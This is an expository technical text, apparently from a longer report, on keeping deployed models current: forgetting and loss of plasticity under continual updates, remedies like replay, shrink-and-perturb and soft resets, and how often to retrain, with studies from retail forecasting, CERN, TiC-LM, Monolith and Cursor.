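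The case for changing weights is stronger when a model must learn new skills. The researchers trained the model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which automatically rewrites the prompt in response to errors, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 points but lost nearly all of this gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompts, however, because an operator could keep a separate prompt for each task and switch between them.

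Changing weights should also work better than supplying context when weak patterns are spread over thousands of documents, since no single passage contains them. The researchers tested this by predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. With self-distillation, accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while the prompt-based methods got worse. But each year had only 50 test reports, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the result is suggestive at best.

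Both approaches helped agents that carry out tasks in a web application. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model written notes from earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step Gmail tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%. The two models and their sources of experience differed, so the results don't show which approach is better.

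In-Place TTT made little difference in this study, but the researchers trained it on at most 52 million tokens per stage, while Feng and colleagues had used 35 billion. It also discards its test-time updates after each input, so it can adapt to the style of one document but not to a trend that develops over years. To follow a lasting change, a model has to keep its updates or train further, for example on new web data.

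## How long-running updates damage neural networks

Keeping updates for months or years can damage a network in two ways that the convex tracking theory leaves out. The first is forgetting, where an update that helps on new data worsens predictions for conditions that persist elsewhere or return later. The second is loss of plasticity, where the network becomes slower to learn anything new. A method that prevents one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

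### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose a demand forecaster predicts w₁ + w₂h, where h is 1 during a heatwave and 0 in normal weather. True demand is exactly 1 unit in normal weather and 3 in a heatwave. The training data contained no heatwaves, so the released weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. When a heatwave begins, the model takes gradient steps on half the squared error with a step size of 0.25, so each step moves both weights by a quarter of the forecast error.

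| Updates during the heatwave | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error, heatwave | Squared error, normal weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Many | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the updates, the heatwave forecast is exact, but the forecast for normal weather is 2 instead of 1. Weights of 1 and 2 would fit both conditions. The updates don't reach these values because heatwave data determine only the sum of the weights, and a gradient step divides the correction equally between the two.

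The same change would have been useful if demand in normal weather had also risen to 2, because the final weights would then be right for both conditions. Data from the heatwave alone cannot show whether a change to the shared weight w₁ will help or damage forecasts for normal weather.

When normal weather returns and labels arrive promptly, the updated model's squared errors are 1, 0.56, 0.32 and so on, about 2.3 in total. The frozen model's squared error is 4 on every heatwave forecast, so updating does better if the heatwave lasts at least two steps. But if labels take 24 steps to become usable, the updated model makes 24 forecasts with a squared error of 1 before it can start to recover.

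If normal weather never returned, forgetting the old forecast would do no harm, and effort spent preserving it would be wasted. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore question the assumption that a learner should retain all its past tasks. If normal weather and heatwaves keep recurring, forgetting in this example shrinks by itself, because the error at each return to normal weather is half the previous one. Replaying stored normal days during the heatwave makes forgetting shrink faster.

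Another remedy is to hold w₁ at 1 and update only w₂, which leads directly to the weights that fit both conditions. He, Bai and Yang (2026) analyse this choice for linear models in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*. They compare training all the parameters with "frozen training", which fixes a shared set and trains only the task-specific ones. Frozen training causes less forgetting when the tasks' best parameters are close together. The further apart these are, the more parameters must be trained to minimise forgetting.

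### Forgetting in larger networks

Updating a network on new conditions can greatly reduce its accuracy on earlier ones, even when the task stays the same. *PRISM-AMC* (2026) trained a network to recognise how a radio signal encodes its data, under five signal conditions in sequence. After ordinary fine-tuning on all five, accuracy was 99.5% on the last condition and 78.9% on the first. Accuracy on the first four conditions had fallen by an average of 10.5 percentage points since the network learned them. Penalising changes to parameters that mattered for earlier conditions barely helped. The paper's method, which restricts the direction of each gradient step, reduced the average drop to 5.7 points without storing old data.

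A network can also forget a skill one part at a time. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), a robot learned a series of sandwich-assembly tasks. Right after learning the first task, it completed all four steps. After one more task, it skipped the steak on that first task and handled only the bread, and after four more it completed none of the steps. With replay of either stored or generated examples, it still completed the first task after learning four others, but less precisely. For example, it dropped an egg on the way to the bread.

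Replay preserves performance under old conditions only while data from those conditions remain available. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated vehicles on four parking tasks, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three algorithms got worse at old tasks after each switch. The third, SAC, kept its performance while its replay buffer, which held the latest million examples, still contained enough from the old tasks.

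For large pretrained models, recent work suggests that the composition of the replayed data matters as well as its amount. *Replay on Demand* (2026) studies continued pretraining, in which developers train a language model further on new text. Devoting a fixed 17% or 32% of each batch to replay reduced forgetting in every category of knowledge, but the categories most forgotten without replay were still the most forgotten. If two categories differed by 10 units of forgetting without replay, they typically still differed by 9.3 units at the 17% share and 7.8 at the 32% share. A method that chose replay data according to what the model was currently forgetting reduced this difference to 3.9 units. It replayed little at first and more as forgetting appeared, with an average replay share of 24%.

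Tests under familiar conditions can miss forgetting. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Pi0, a pretrained robot-control model, on a series of tasks with replay. The model performed earlier tasks almost as well as before under the training conditions, but its performance on them fell sharply when conditions changed, and the gap widened as fine-tuning continued. An operator who tests the model only on stored examples from old conditions could therefore conclude that updating is harmless when it has made the model more fragile. The result comes from one model and one replay method, so it may not apply to others.

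### Recovering old data at Bosch

Factories often cannot keep the records that replay needs, because of data volume or storage rules. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCL, a method for recovering old examples from the network itself. Gradient training tends to push a classifier towards weights that separate the classes by the widest possible margin. These weights contain information about the training examples, which ReCL uses to reconstruct approximate versions of them. It then replays the reconstructions alongside the current data.

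Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on three image datasets, a public industrial dataset and data from Bosch, the engineering company. The Bosch tests covered predictive maintenance in high-volume precision machining and streaming machine data. Adding ReCL to existing methods of continual updating produced large gains throughout. The reconstructed examples thus helped keep performance on old tasks from falling as the model learned new ones.

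These gains measure how much an updated model benefits from forgetting less, not whether it beats a frozen model, which forgets nothing and may be adequate if the machines change little. ReCL also deals more convincingly with the volume of data than with rules about keeping it. If a rule forbids a factory to keep certain records, a network from which someone can reconstruct them may also break that rule.

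### Warm starts

An updated network can be worse than one trained afresh, even when the old data is kept. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset until they converged, then continued training them on the whole dataset. They compared these warm-started networks with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. Both halves came from the same distribution and the old half stayed in the training set, so neither drift nor missing data could explain a difference in performance.

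| Model and optimizer | Dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | House numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The accuracies are for images outside the training set. In the ResNet example that Ash and Adams examined most closely, both networks fitted the training images equally well, so the warm start damaged generalisation. Even a few passes through the first half of the training images caused some damage. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, was hardly affected.

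Some combinations of step size and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights. The final weights of these networks also had little correlation with their starting weights, so the networks generalised well only after losing most of what they had gained from the warm start.

Ash and Adams found a remedy, shrink and perturb, that takes less compute. Before each new round of training, it replaces every weight θ with λθ plus a little random noise, where λ is between 0 and 1. In simple networks, shrinking the weights keeps the ranking of the classes but makes the predictions less confident.

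This lower confidence makes the gradients from old and new examples closer in size. Suppose a two-class network gives log-odds of 4 to the correct class of an old example and to the wrong class of a new one. The gradients with respect to the log-odds have sizes 0.018 and 0.982, so the new example has 55 times as much influence. If shrinking halves the log-odds, the sizes become 0.119 and 0.881, and the ratio falls to about 7.

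The accuracies in the table are low for these datasets, partly because Ash and Adams used neither data augmentation nor a step-size schedule. A well-tuned system might be harmed less. Ash and Adams distinguish this problem from fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small dataset, where starting from existing weights often helps greatly.

### Learning over thousands of tasks

A longer series of updates can lower even training accuracy. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) describe loss of plasticity as a problem distinct from those of convex continual learning. In the tracking bound, each update removes the same fraction of the remaining error, however many updates came before it, whereas a network that loses plasticity removes a shrinking fraction as updates accumulate.

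*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can lose its ability to learn over a long sequence of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to distinguish two of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, such as stop signs and school buses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, then classified 200 new images of the same two classes. It kept all its weights for the next task except those of the output layer. The score covered only the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not directly lower it.

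The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about 6 million updates, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear classifier, depending on the step size. The architecture and optimizer affected when the decline began, but accuracy fell severely across a wide range of choices. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline for at least 5,000 tasks, as did shrink and perturb.

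In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues compared continued training with retraining from scratch. An 18-layer residual network started with five CIFAR-100 classes and received five more at a time until it had all 100. It kept training on all earlier classes, with data augmentation, a weight penalty and a step-size schedule. At first the updated network was more accurate than a fresh one trained on the same classes. It began to fall behind after 40 classes, or roughly 180,000 updates, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Replaying all the earlier data did not prevent this loss or the damage from warm starts.

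These tasks changed abruptly, but slow drift can have the same effect. Dohare and colleagues also trained small networks on 3 million examples in which one input bit flipped at regular intervals. The rule that produced the labels stayed fixed, but it was too complex for the networks to represent, so their best parameters changed as the inputs did. For all six activation functions they tested, prediction error fell at first and later rose. For two of the most common functions, it rose as high as a linear model's.

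Loss of plasticity is a stronger argument for retraining a network than for freezing it. A network frozen after learning to distinguish stop signs from buses would have no basis for telling cats from houses, so even an updated network that learns no better than a linear classifier would beat it. Freezing is the better response to loss of plasticity only when drift is so small that the accumulated damage from updating outweighs the benefit of tracking the drift.

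### Signs inside the network

Dohare and colleagues looked for the causes in networks that learned 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels in a different random order. Up to 25% of the hidden units became dead, meaning they output zero for every image in a sample. A ReLU unit, a common type, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When it outputs zero for every example, the gradients of its incoming weights are zero too, so gradient steps cannot revive it.

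The average size of the weights also grew, which can slow gradient descent by making the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. Meanwhile, the units' outputs became more alike, as measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent signals a layer produces. Two equally strong signals give an effective rank of 2, but if one has 99% of the total strength, the effective rank is 1.06.

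These three measures do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made it worse without much change in any of them. Adam did far more damage than plain SGD and left about 60% of units dead.

Prakash, He and colleagues propose a more direct explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026). They found that before a network fails to learn a new task, the loss becomes almost flat in most directions around the weights where training on that task starts. Gradient descent then has little slope to follow. In the tracking bound, lower curvature means a longer lag, so by analogy a network that has been updated for a long time could fall behind even if drift does not speed up.

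It is uncertain how much of this applies to large pretrained models. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. The results for Pi0 and continued pretraining concern forgetting, so they do not show whether such models also become slower to learn.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy keeps replacing the units that contribute least. Backpropagation is the standard way of computing a network's gradients, and continual backpropagation adds a small amount of random renewal to each gradient step. It tracks the usefulness u of every hidden unit:

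u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and the sum covers its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The method occasionally picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, draws new random incoming weights for it and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect predictions at first. The method then waits a fixed number of updates before it can replace that unit again, since the unit would otherwise have the lowest score.

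In the CIFAR-100 experiment, continual backpropagation replaced only about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates. It reached a final accuracy of 76.1% and eliminated the gap to the retrained network, which shrink and perturb only reduced. On the ImageNet pairs, it did better than every other method tested. But a unit's score reflects recent use, so removing a low-scoring unit could still cause forgetting if the unit mattered only for a condition that had been absent for a long time.

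### Soft resets

An operator could also restore plasticity by returning the whole network to its initial weights, but this discards everything it has learned. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, make the return partial, and stronger when the data appear to have changed. Before each gradient step, their method moves the weights θ towards their initial values θ₀ and increases the step size α:

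θ̃ = γθ + (1 − γ)θ₀

α̃ = α(γ² + (1 − γ²)/s²)

The step then starts from θ̃ and uses α̃. With γ = 1 this is ordinary SGD, and with γ = 0 it is a full reset followed by a large step. The constant s, at most 1, is the assumed uncertainty about the current weights divided by the uncertainty about the initial ones. For example, if a weight has moved from 0 to 2, then with γ = 0.9 and s = 0.5 the method pulls it back to 1.8 and makes the step 57% larger.

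The method estimates γ from the stream. After scoring its predictions on a new batch, it starts from γ = 1 and takes one or more gradient steps on γ to make the batch's labels more probable. γ stays near 1 if the current weights predict the labels well, and falls if weights closer to the initial ones, with some random variation, would predict them better. Each layer has its own values, so some layers can reset further than others. Titsias and Galashov had already applied a filter based on the same idea to a network's final layer. γ plays the same role as ρ in the filter for an optimum that returns to its mean.

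Galashov and colleagues tested soft resets on sequences of tasks made from 10,000 images, with either the pixels permuted or the labels assigned at random. Soft resets always did better than full resets at the task boundaries, although only the full resets used the locations of those boundaries. The estimated γ fell sharply when a new task began. In another test, some images kept their true labels and others received new random labels for each task. Soft resets and ordinary SGD performed about equally well when tasks were very short, but the advantage of soft resets grew as tasks became longer. A version of soft resets that also tracked the uncertainty of every weight did best but needed more computation.

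These tests measured how quickly the network could fit each new task. Galashov and colleagues did not design the method to prevent forgetting, and a strong pull towards the initial weights may well increase it. Those weights are from before any training, whereas the resets that stopped collapse under entropy minimisation returned a model to its released weights. For a deployed model, the released weights would be a safer target because they retain what it learned before release. But they may restore less plasticity, since in Ash and Adams's experiments even a few passes through the data made a network a worse starting point.

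## How often to update

Frequent updates keep a model's parameters close to the current optimum, but each update takes computing and staff time and may make the model worse.

### A cost model

Suppose that each retraining costs K and makes the model as good as new. The daily loss from staleness then grows by c each day until the next retraining. If the operator retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

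K/T + cT/2

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

T = √(2K/c)

If K is $200 and c is $4, the best interval is 10 days. The operator then spends $20 a day on retraining and loses $20 a day to staleness. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 days would raise the daily total from $40 to $50. A rough estimate of c is therefore good enough, because an error of a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two and raises the cost by 25%.

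Cheaper updates justify updating more often. If a small update cost $2 instead of $200 and worked as well as retraining, the best interval would be one day and the total cost would be $4 a day. *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that uses a version of the Kalman filter to update only the weights with the largest gradients. In four case studies, this kept models at least as accurate as fine-tuning did, and each update took much less time.

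The daily loss grows linearly if the optimum follows a random walk, as in the one-number model. If the optimum moves steadily in one direction, the daily loss grows as bt² and the best interval is (3K/(2b))^(1/3). In that case, halving the cost of retraining shortens the interval by 21%, compared with 29% for the random walk.

### Drift that levels off

The loss from staleness often stops growing, for example when the optimum keeps returning to a mean. Suppose the daily loss t days after retraining is M(1 − e^(−t/s)), which grows by about M/s a day at first and then levels off at M. Compared with leaving a fully stale model in place, one retraining saves at most M × s in total, so it is worthwhile only if its cost, K, is less than M × s.

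With the same $200 cost and initial growth of $4 a day, a loss that levels off at $40 a day gives an s of 10 days, and a retraining can save up to $400. The best interval is about 17 days, at a total cost of about $32.50 a day. If the loss levels off at $20 a day, s is 5 days and a retraining can save at most $100, so the operator should never retrain. An operator who looked only at the first few days of staleness would choose a 10-day interval in both cases.

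Late labels strengthen the case against retraining. If the newest usable labels are 10 days old, a retrained model starts out 10 days stale. If the loss grows without limit, this delay adds $40 a day to the cost of every schedule but leaves the best interval at 10 days. If the loss instead levels off at $40, the delay cuts the most a retraining can save from $400 to $147, and no schedule is worth its cost.

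### A year of retail forecasts

*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when a retailer retrains them less often. It used two datasets, one with daily sales for 28,298 combinations of product and store at Walmart and the other with weekly sales for 15,053 products from 46 mostly online retailers. The ten models were linear regression, four methods built from decision trees and five neural networks. Each was a global model, with one set of parameters for all the series. Two took too long to train on the daily data, so only eight ran on both datasets.

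During the year-long test, the models forecast the next 28 days from each day in the daily data and the next 13 weeks from each week in the weekly data. Zanotti compared ten retraining schedules for each dataset, from once a week to never. Each retraining used all the data up to that point. Between retrainings, the parameters stayed fixed, but the inputs still included recent sales.

The table gives results for the daily data. The point error is the root mean squared error divided by the error of a naive forecast on the training data. The quantile loss measures how well a model predicts the range of possible sales, which a retailer needs to decide how much spare stock to keep.

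| Model | Point error: weekly | Monthly | Never | Quantile loss: weekly | Monthly | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.274 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.254 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.252 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.272 |
| MLP (network) | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.277 |
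| TCN (network) | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| NBEATSx (network) | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| NHITS (network) | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.279 |

In Zanotti's tests, models that were never retrained gave point forecasts about as good as those retrained every week. However, for seven of the eight models, quantile loss was 2 to 5% higher without retraining. The width of each forecast range was based on the model's errors during a held-out period. Without retraining, that period was probably up to a year out of date by the end of the test. If so, recalculating the widths from more recent errors would undo some of the increase in quantile loss with little computation and no change to the model's parameters.

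On the weekly data, retraining less often sometimes improved the point forecasts. The error of NHITS was 1.71 with weekly retraining, 1.56 with retraining every four weeks and 1.45 without retraining. This is weaker evidence against retraining than it looks, because the score without retraining depends on a single training run, while the score with weekly retraining averages over dozens of runs, some of which may have produced poor models.

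Several models also fitted the weekly data poorly. Linear regression had an error of about 7.5, five times that of the best network. The TCN and an LSTM network both had an error of 1.960 on all ten schedules, apparently because they had learned to give almost the same forecast whatever the recent sales were. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how often to retrain a better model. Their quantile losses, however, rose by about 12% without retraining.

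Zanotti assumed that the underlying sales patterns did not drift significantly. The datasets also leave out products with short histories, since each series needed at least two or three years of data. A retailer that keeps adding new products might gain more from retraining.

### What less retraining saves

Zanotti estimated the computing cost for a retailer of Walmart's size, with 200,000 products in each of 5,000 stores, assuming a price of $3.50 per hour of computing time. On the daily data, a year of forecasts cost an average of $755,000 with weekly retraining, $380,000 with monthly retraining and $270,000 with no retraining.

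Compared with weekly retraining, monthly retraining saved 70 to 72% of computing time for linear regression and the tree methods, but only 25 to 38% for the networks. The networks saved less because they spent a larger share of their time producing daily forecasts, which have to be made whether or not the parameters change. The running times imply that, with weekly retraining, forecasting took about 60% of the MLP's computing time and about 7% of linear regression's. A cost model for retraining should therefore exclude the time spent producing forecasts.

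Zanotti anticipates the objection that these sums are negligible for a large retailer, and replies that the savings do not reduce accuracy, especially for point forecasts. But the retailer in this example has a billion combinations of product and store, so monthly retraining saves about 0.04 cents a year on each. Slightly worse quantile forecasts would cancel that saving if they caused one extra $1 loss a year for every 2,700 combinations. So the case for monthly retraining depends more on accuracy staying nearly the same than on the savings in computing.

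### Why shared parameters age slowly

A global model may need fewer updates because it can follow changes in a single series through its inputs. Suppose a model forecasts each product's sales as a shared weight times the product's average sales over the last week. If one product's sales double, that average doubles too, and the weight is still right. A separate model whose only parameter is that product's average sales level would need to be updated.

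Changes in individual series also tend to cancel out. If the best weight for each of n series changes independently, the best shared weight typically moves only 1/√n as far, or 1/168 as far for 28,298 series. A shock that affects every series in the same way, as the French lockdown did with electricity demand, does not cancel out. Retraining also adds little new information when the history is long, since a week adds less than 1% to two years of data.

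*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) compared global models with exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two standard methods that fit each series separately. This second study added a dataset of 2,557 daily series from finance, industry and other fields. The table gives point errors.

| Model | Mixed series: weekly | Monthly | Never | Walmart: weekly | Monthly | Never |
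|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, separate | 1.606 | 2.035 | 5.449 | 0.747 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| ARIMA, separate | 1.621 | 2.056 | 5.674 | not run | not run | not run |
| Linear regression, global | 1.578 | 1.578 | 1.584 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.758 |
| NBEATSx, global | 1.625 | 1.475 | 1.498 | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.796 |

Zanotti attributes the difference to learning across series, but the comparison is flawed. Exponential smoothing normally updates its estimate of a series' level with each new observation, even if the smoothing parameters stay fixed. In this test, forecasts from the separate models did not change during the year unless Zanotti refitted them, so they apparently ignored new data, while the global models kept receiving recent values as inputs. Much of the difference may therefore come from access to recent data and not from sharing parameters.

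### Forecasts that change less

Retraining can also make forecasts change sharply. If a store orders stock on Monday for a date three weeks away, and Tuesday's forecast for that date is very different, the store may have to change its order. Zanotti measured the relative change between successive forecasts for the same date.

On the Walmart data, retraining monthly instead of weekly reduced this change from 0.120 to 0.039 for CatBoost and from 0.497 to 0.086 for the TCN. The other six models barely became more stable, and the MLP's forecasts changed slightly more. Without retraining, the change for the TCN was only 0.003, so its forecasts barely responded to new sales. Its point error stayed the same, so the revisions it made with retraining had not improved accuracy.

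Zanotti recommends retraining about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks for weekly data. Those intervals are a sensible default for series this stable. Neither study tested small updates between retrainings.

### Updates triggered by errors

With a fixed schedule, an operator retrains the model even when the data hasn't changed, and responds late when it changes suddenly. The operator can instead update when a drift detector signals a change. Some detectors compare recent inputs with the training inputs, and others monitor the model's errors.

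Both kinds of detector give false alarms. A mild winter can set off a detector that monitors inputs even if the model's parameters are still the best. A detector that monitors errors can react to noisier labels. If the variance of the noise doubles, the squared error rises, but retraining cannot reverse the increase. Each false alarm costs K in the cost model, so if K is $200, one every 20 days adds $10 a day.

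Accumulating evidence over time reduces false alarms. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, use the following steps for each forecast:

1. Turn the latest error into a surprise score s, calibrated to average zero when nothing has changed.
2. Update the accumulated surprise: u ← λu + s, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. If u reaches a threshold h, take a gradient step and reduce u.
4. Otherwise, leave the parameters as they are.

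With λ = 0.97, the value used in the experiments, a persistent average surprise of μ builds up in u to μ/(1 − λ), or about 33μ. Random noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only by a factor of 4.1. The signal-to-noise ratio for persistent drift is therefore about eight times higher in u than in a single score.

If nothing has changed and no score is larger than b in size, the probability that u is above the threshold at a given step is at most

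exp(−h²(1 − λ²)/(2b²))

With b = 1, this limit is 5% for a threshold of 10 and 0.13% for a threshold of 15. The higher threshold also delays useful updates. If drift raises the average surprise to 0.6, u takes about 23 steps to reach 10 and about 46 to reach 15. At an average surprise of 0.4, u levels off at about 13, so only a run of noise could take it past 15. The limit applies only while the calibration is right, and Soriano and colleagues warn that a trigger calibrated before release can go out of date.

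### How much of the gain a trigger keeps

Soriano and colleagues tested the trigger on a frozen forecaster with a small trainable adapter, comparing it with updating the adapter at every step and with never updating it. They used seven synthetic streams with different kinds of drift, each about 450,000 steps long. The table gives squared errors for four of the streams.

| Kind of drift | Frozen | Updated at every step | Triggered updates | Steps with a triggered update |
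|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1.945 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 53% |
| Recurring seasons | 0.476 | 0.362 | 0.365 | 41% |
| Long stable periods between changes | 1.912 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 57% |
| Bursts of corrupted data, then lasting difficulty | 1.283 | 1.034 | 1.033 | 78% |

Across the seven streams, the trigger made 52% as many updates as a schedule that updates at every step. On six of them, it kept an average of 98.9% of the reduction in squared error. It updated more often where the errors were larger.

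These figures show that about half of the updates were unnecessary, but they don't show that the trigger was good at choosing which to skip. The main comparison did not include a model updated at every second step, which might have done as well as the triggered one. In the random-walk example with q = 0.0001 and σ² = 1, a frozen model has an average error of 0.5 over 10,000 steps. The best steady error is 0.010 when the model learns from every label and about 0.014 when it learns from every second label. Skipping half of the labels on a fixed schedule would keep about 99% of the gain from updating.

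On real data, neither continual nor triggered updating made much difference. On seven of the eight datasets, the frozen, continually updated and triggered models had the same average error to three decimal places. On the eighth, exchange rates, the error was 0.761 for the frozen and triggered models and 0.766 for the model updated at every step. The triggered model avoided this small increase by updating at only 7 to 10% of steps, but the frozen model did just as well. A simple linear model had a lower error, 0.659.

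### Small updates between full retrainings

The right interval can also depend on when labels are available and when an operator can safely change the model. CMS, a particle detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, is to use small neural networks to choose which collisions to record. Conditions change little during a fill, the period when beams circulate in the collider, but radiation damages the detector over longer periods. In *Deployment of ML in Changing Environments*, Barbone, Brown and colleagues (2024) suggest small updates between fills and full retraining during long technical stops at the end of the year.

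Barbone and colleagues simulated this damage in four stages and tested a network that recognises wrongly located collisions. They compared a frozen network, one updated at each stage with small steps, and one whose updates also replayed earlier examples. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Network | Undamaged detector | First stage of damage | Last stage of damage |
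|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.991 | 0.923 | 0.890 |
| Small updates | 0.976 | 0.934 | 0.906 |
| Small updates with replay | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

Small updates alone recovered little of the lost performance, while updates with replay recovered nearly all of it. The network with replay trained on a larger and more varied set of examples at each stage, so newer data may explain only part of its advantage. The simulation supplied exact labels, which the real detector would have to get from a separate analysis. The results do not include a network retrained from scratch.

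### Language models updated every month

Retraining costs far more for large language models, so small updates could save more. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated 11 years of updates using 114 successive collections of web pages, dated May 2013 to July 2024, from the public archive Common Crawl. Most results are for models with 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first collection, then on each later collection in order. In the longer runs, which used 440 billion tokens in all, each update used about 2.9 billion.

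The alternative was to retrain from scratch about every two years. This took seven training runs totaling 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the longer runs of monthly updates used. For each test, Li and colleagues used the newest retrained model available at the time.

The step size, which rises and then falls during each update, was one of the two main features varied in the experiments. When every update reached the same maximum step size, the model predicted new pages well but forgot much of the older web within a few years. Lowering the maximum from one update to the next reduced the forgetting.

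The second feature, replay, had a larger effect on forgetting. One version gave all the collections so far an equal share of the training tokens. By the last update, only about 26 million of the 2.9 billion tokens came from the newest collection, and the model was much worse at predicting new pages. Another version always took half the tokens from the newest collection and split the rest equally among the older ones. Penalties on changing the weights or outputs did not prevent enough forgetting.

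The best combination, a falling maximum step size with a fixed share of replay, came close to the retrained models' loss on general web pages. The saving in computation depends on needing an up-to-date model throughout the 11 years. A developer who needed only the final model could train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the longer run of updates used. Monthly updates had an advantage in this test because the retrained model could be up to two years old. The updated model only roughly matched it, so a newly retrained model would probably do better than an updated one.

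The best amount of replay also depended on the subject. Replay improved predictions about mathematics and the established programming library NumPy, where old pages are still useful, but worsened them for the programming site Stack Overflow and for PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. No single replay share suits every use of a general model. The experiment does not show that a month is the best interval, because all the updated models followed the same monthly schedule.

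### Monolith and the age of served parameters

Recommendation services adopted frequent updates earlier, because users' clicks provide many labels quickly. *Monolith* (2022) describes a production recommender from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Monolith trains online, as users' responses arrive, instead of through periodic retraining, also called batch training. It regularly copies the new parameters to the machines that make recommendations, and the time between copies is called the synchronisation interval. If this interval is long, even a model that trains continuously can make recommendations using old parameters.

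The paper concludes that the interval should be as short as possible for the model to perform best. In the cost model, this is right only if copying uses almost no resources. ByteDance's engineers reduced the network bandwidth needed by letting different parts of the served model come from different moments in training. They also accepted a less reliable backup of the parameters in exchange for speed.

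Comparing synchronisation intervals isolates the effect of fresher weights well, because the model and its training can stay the same while only the age of the served parameters differs. A comparison of online and batch training is harder to interpret, since the online model may also learn from more examples. Retraining a batch model on the same recent data would separate the two effects. The paper's advice comes from recommendation, where interests and available items change quickly, so it doesn't apply to stable retail sales.

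### Cursor's models for programmers

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates its models from users' reactions several times a day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a higher reward more likely. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

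0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns more by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Deploying a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The cycle is short because the training method needs programmers' reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model. Data from an older version give a biased estimate of the next step. A short cycle would be useful even if programmers' habits never changed.

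The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions. The test does not isolate the effect of fresher weights, because Cursor also changed how it trained the model. A model trained the new way and then frozen might have done as well for some time.

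*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and checks the result before release. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data, which limits how short the cycle can usefully be.

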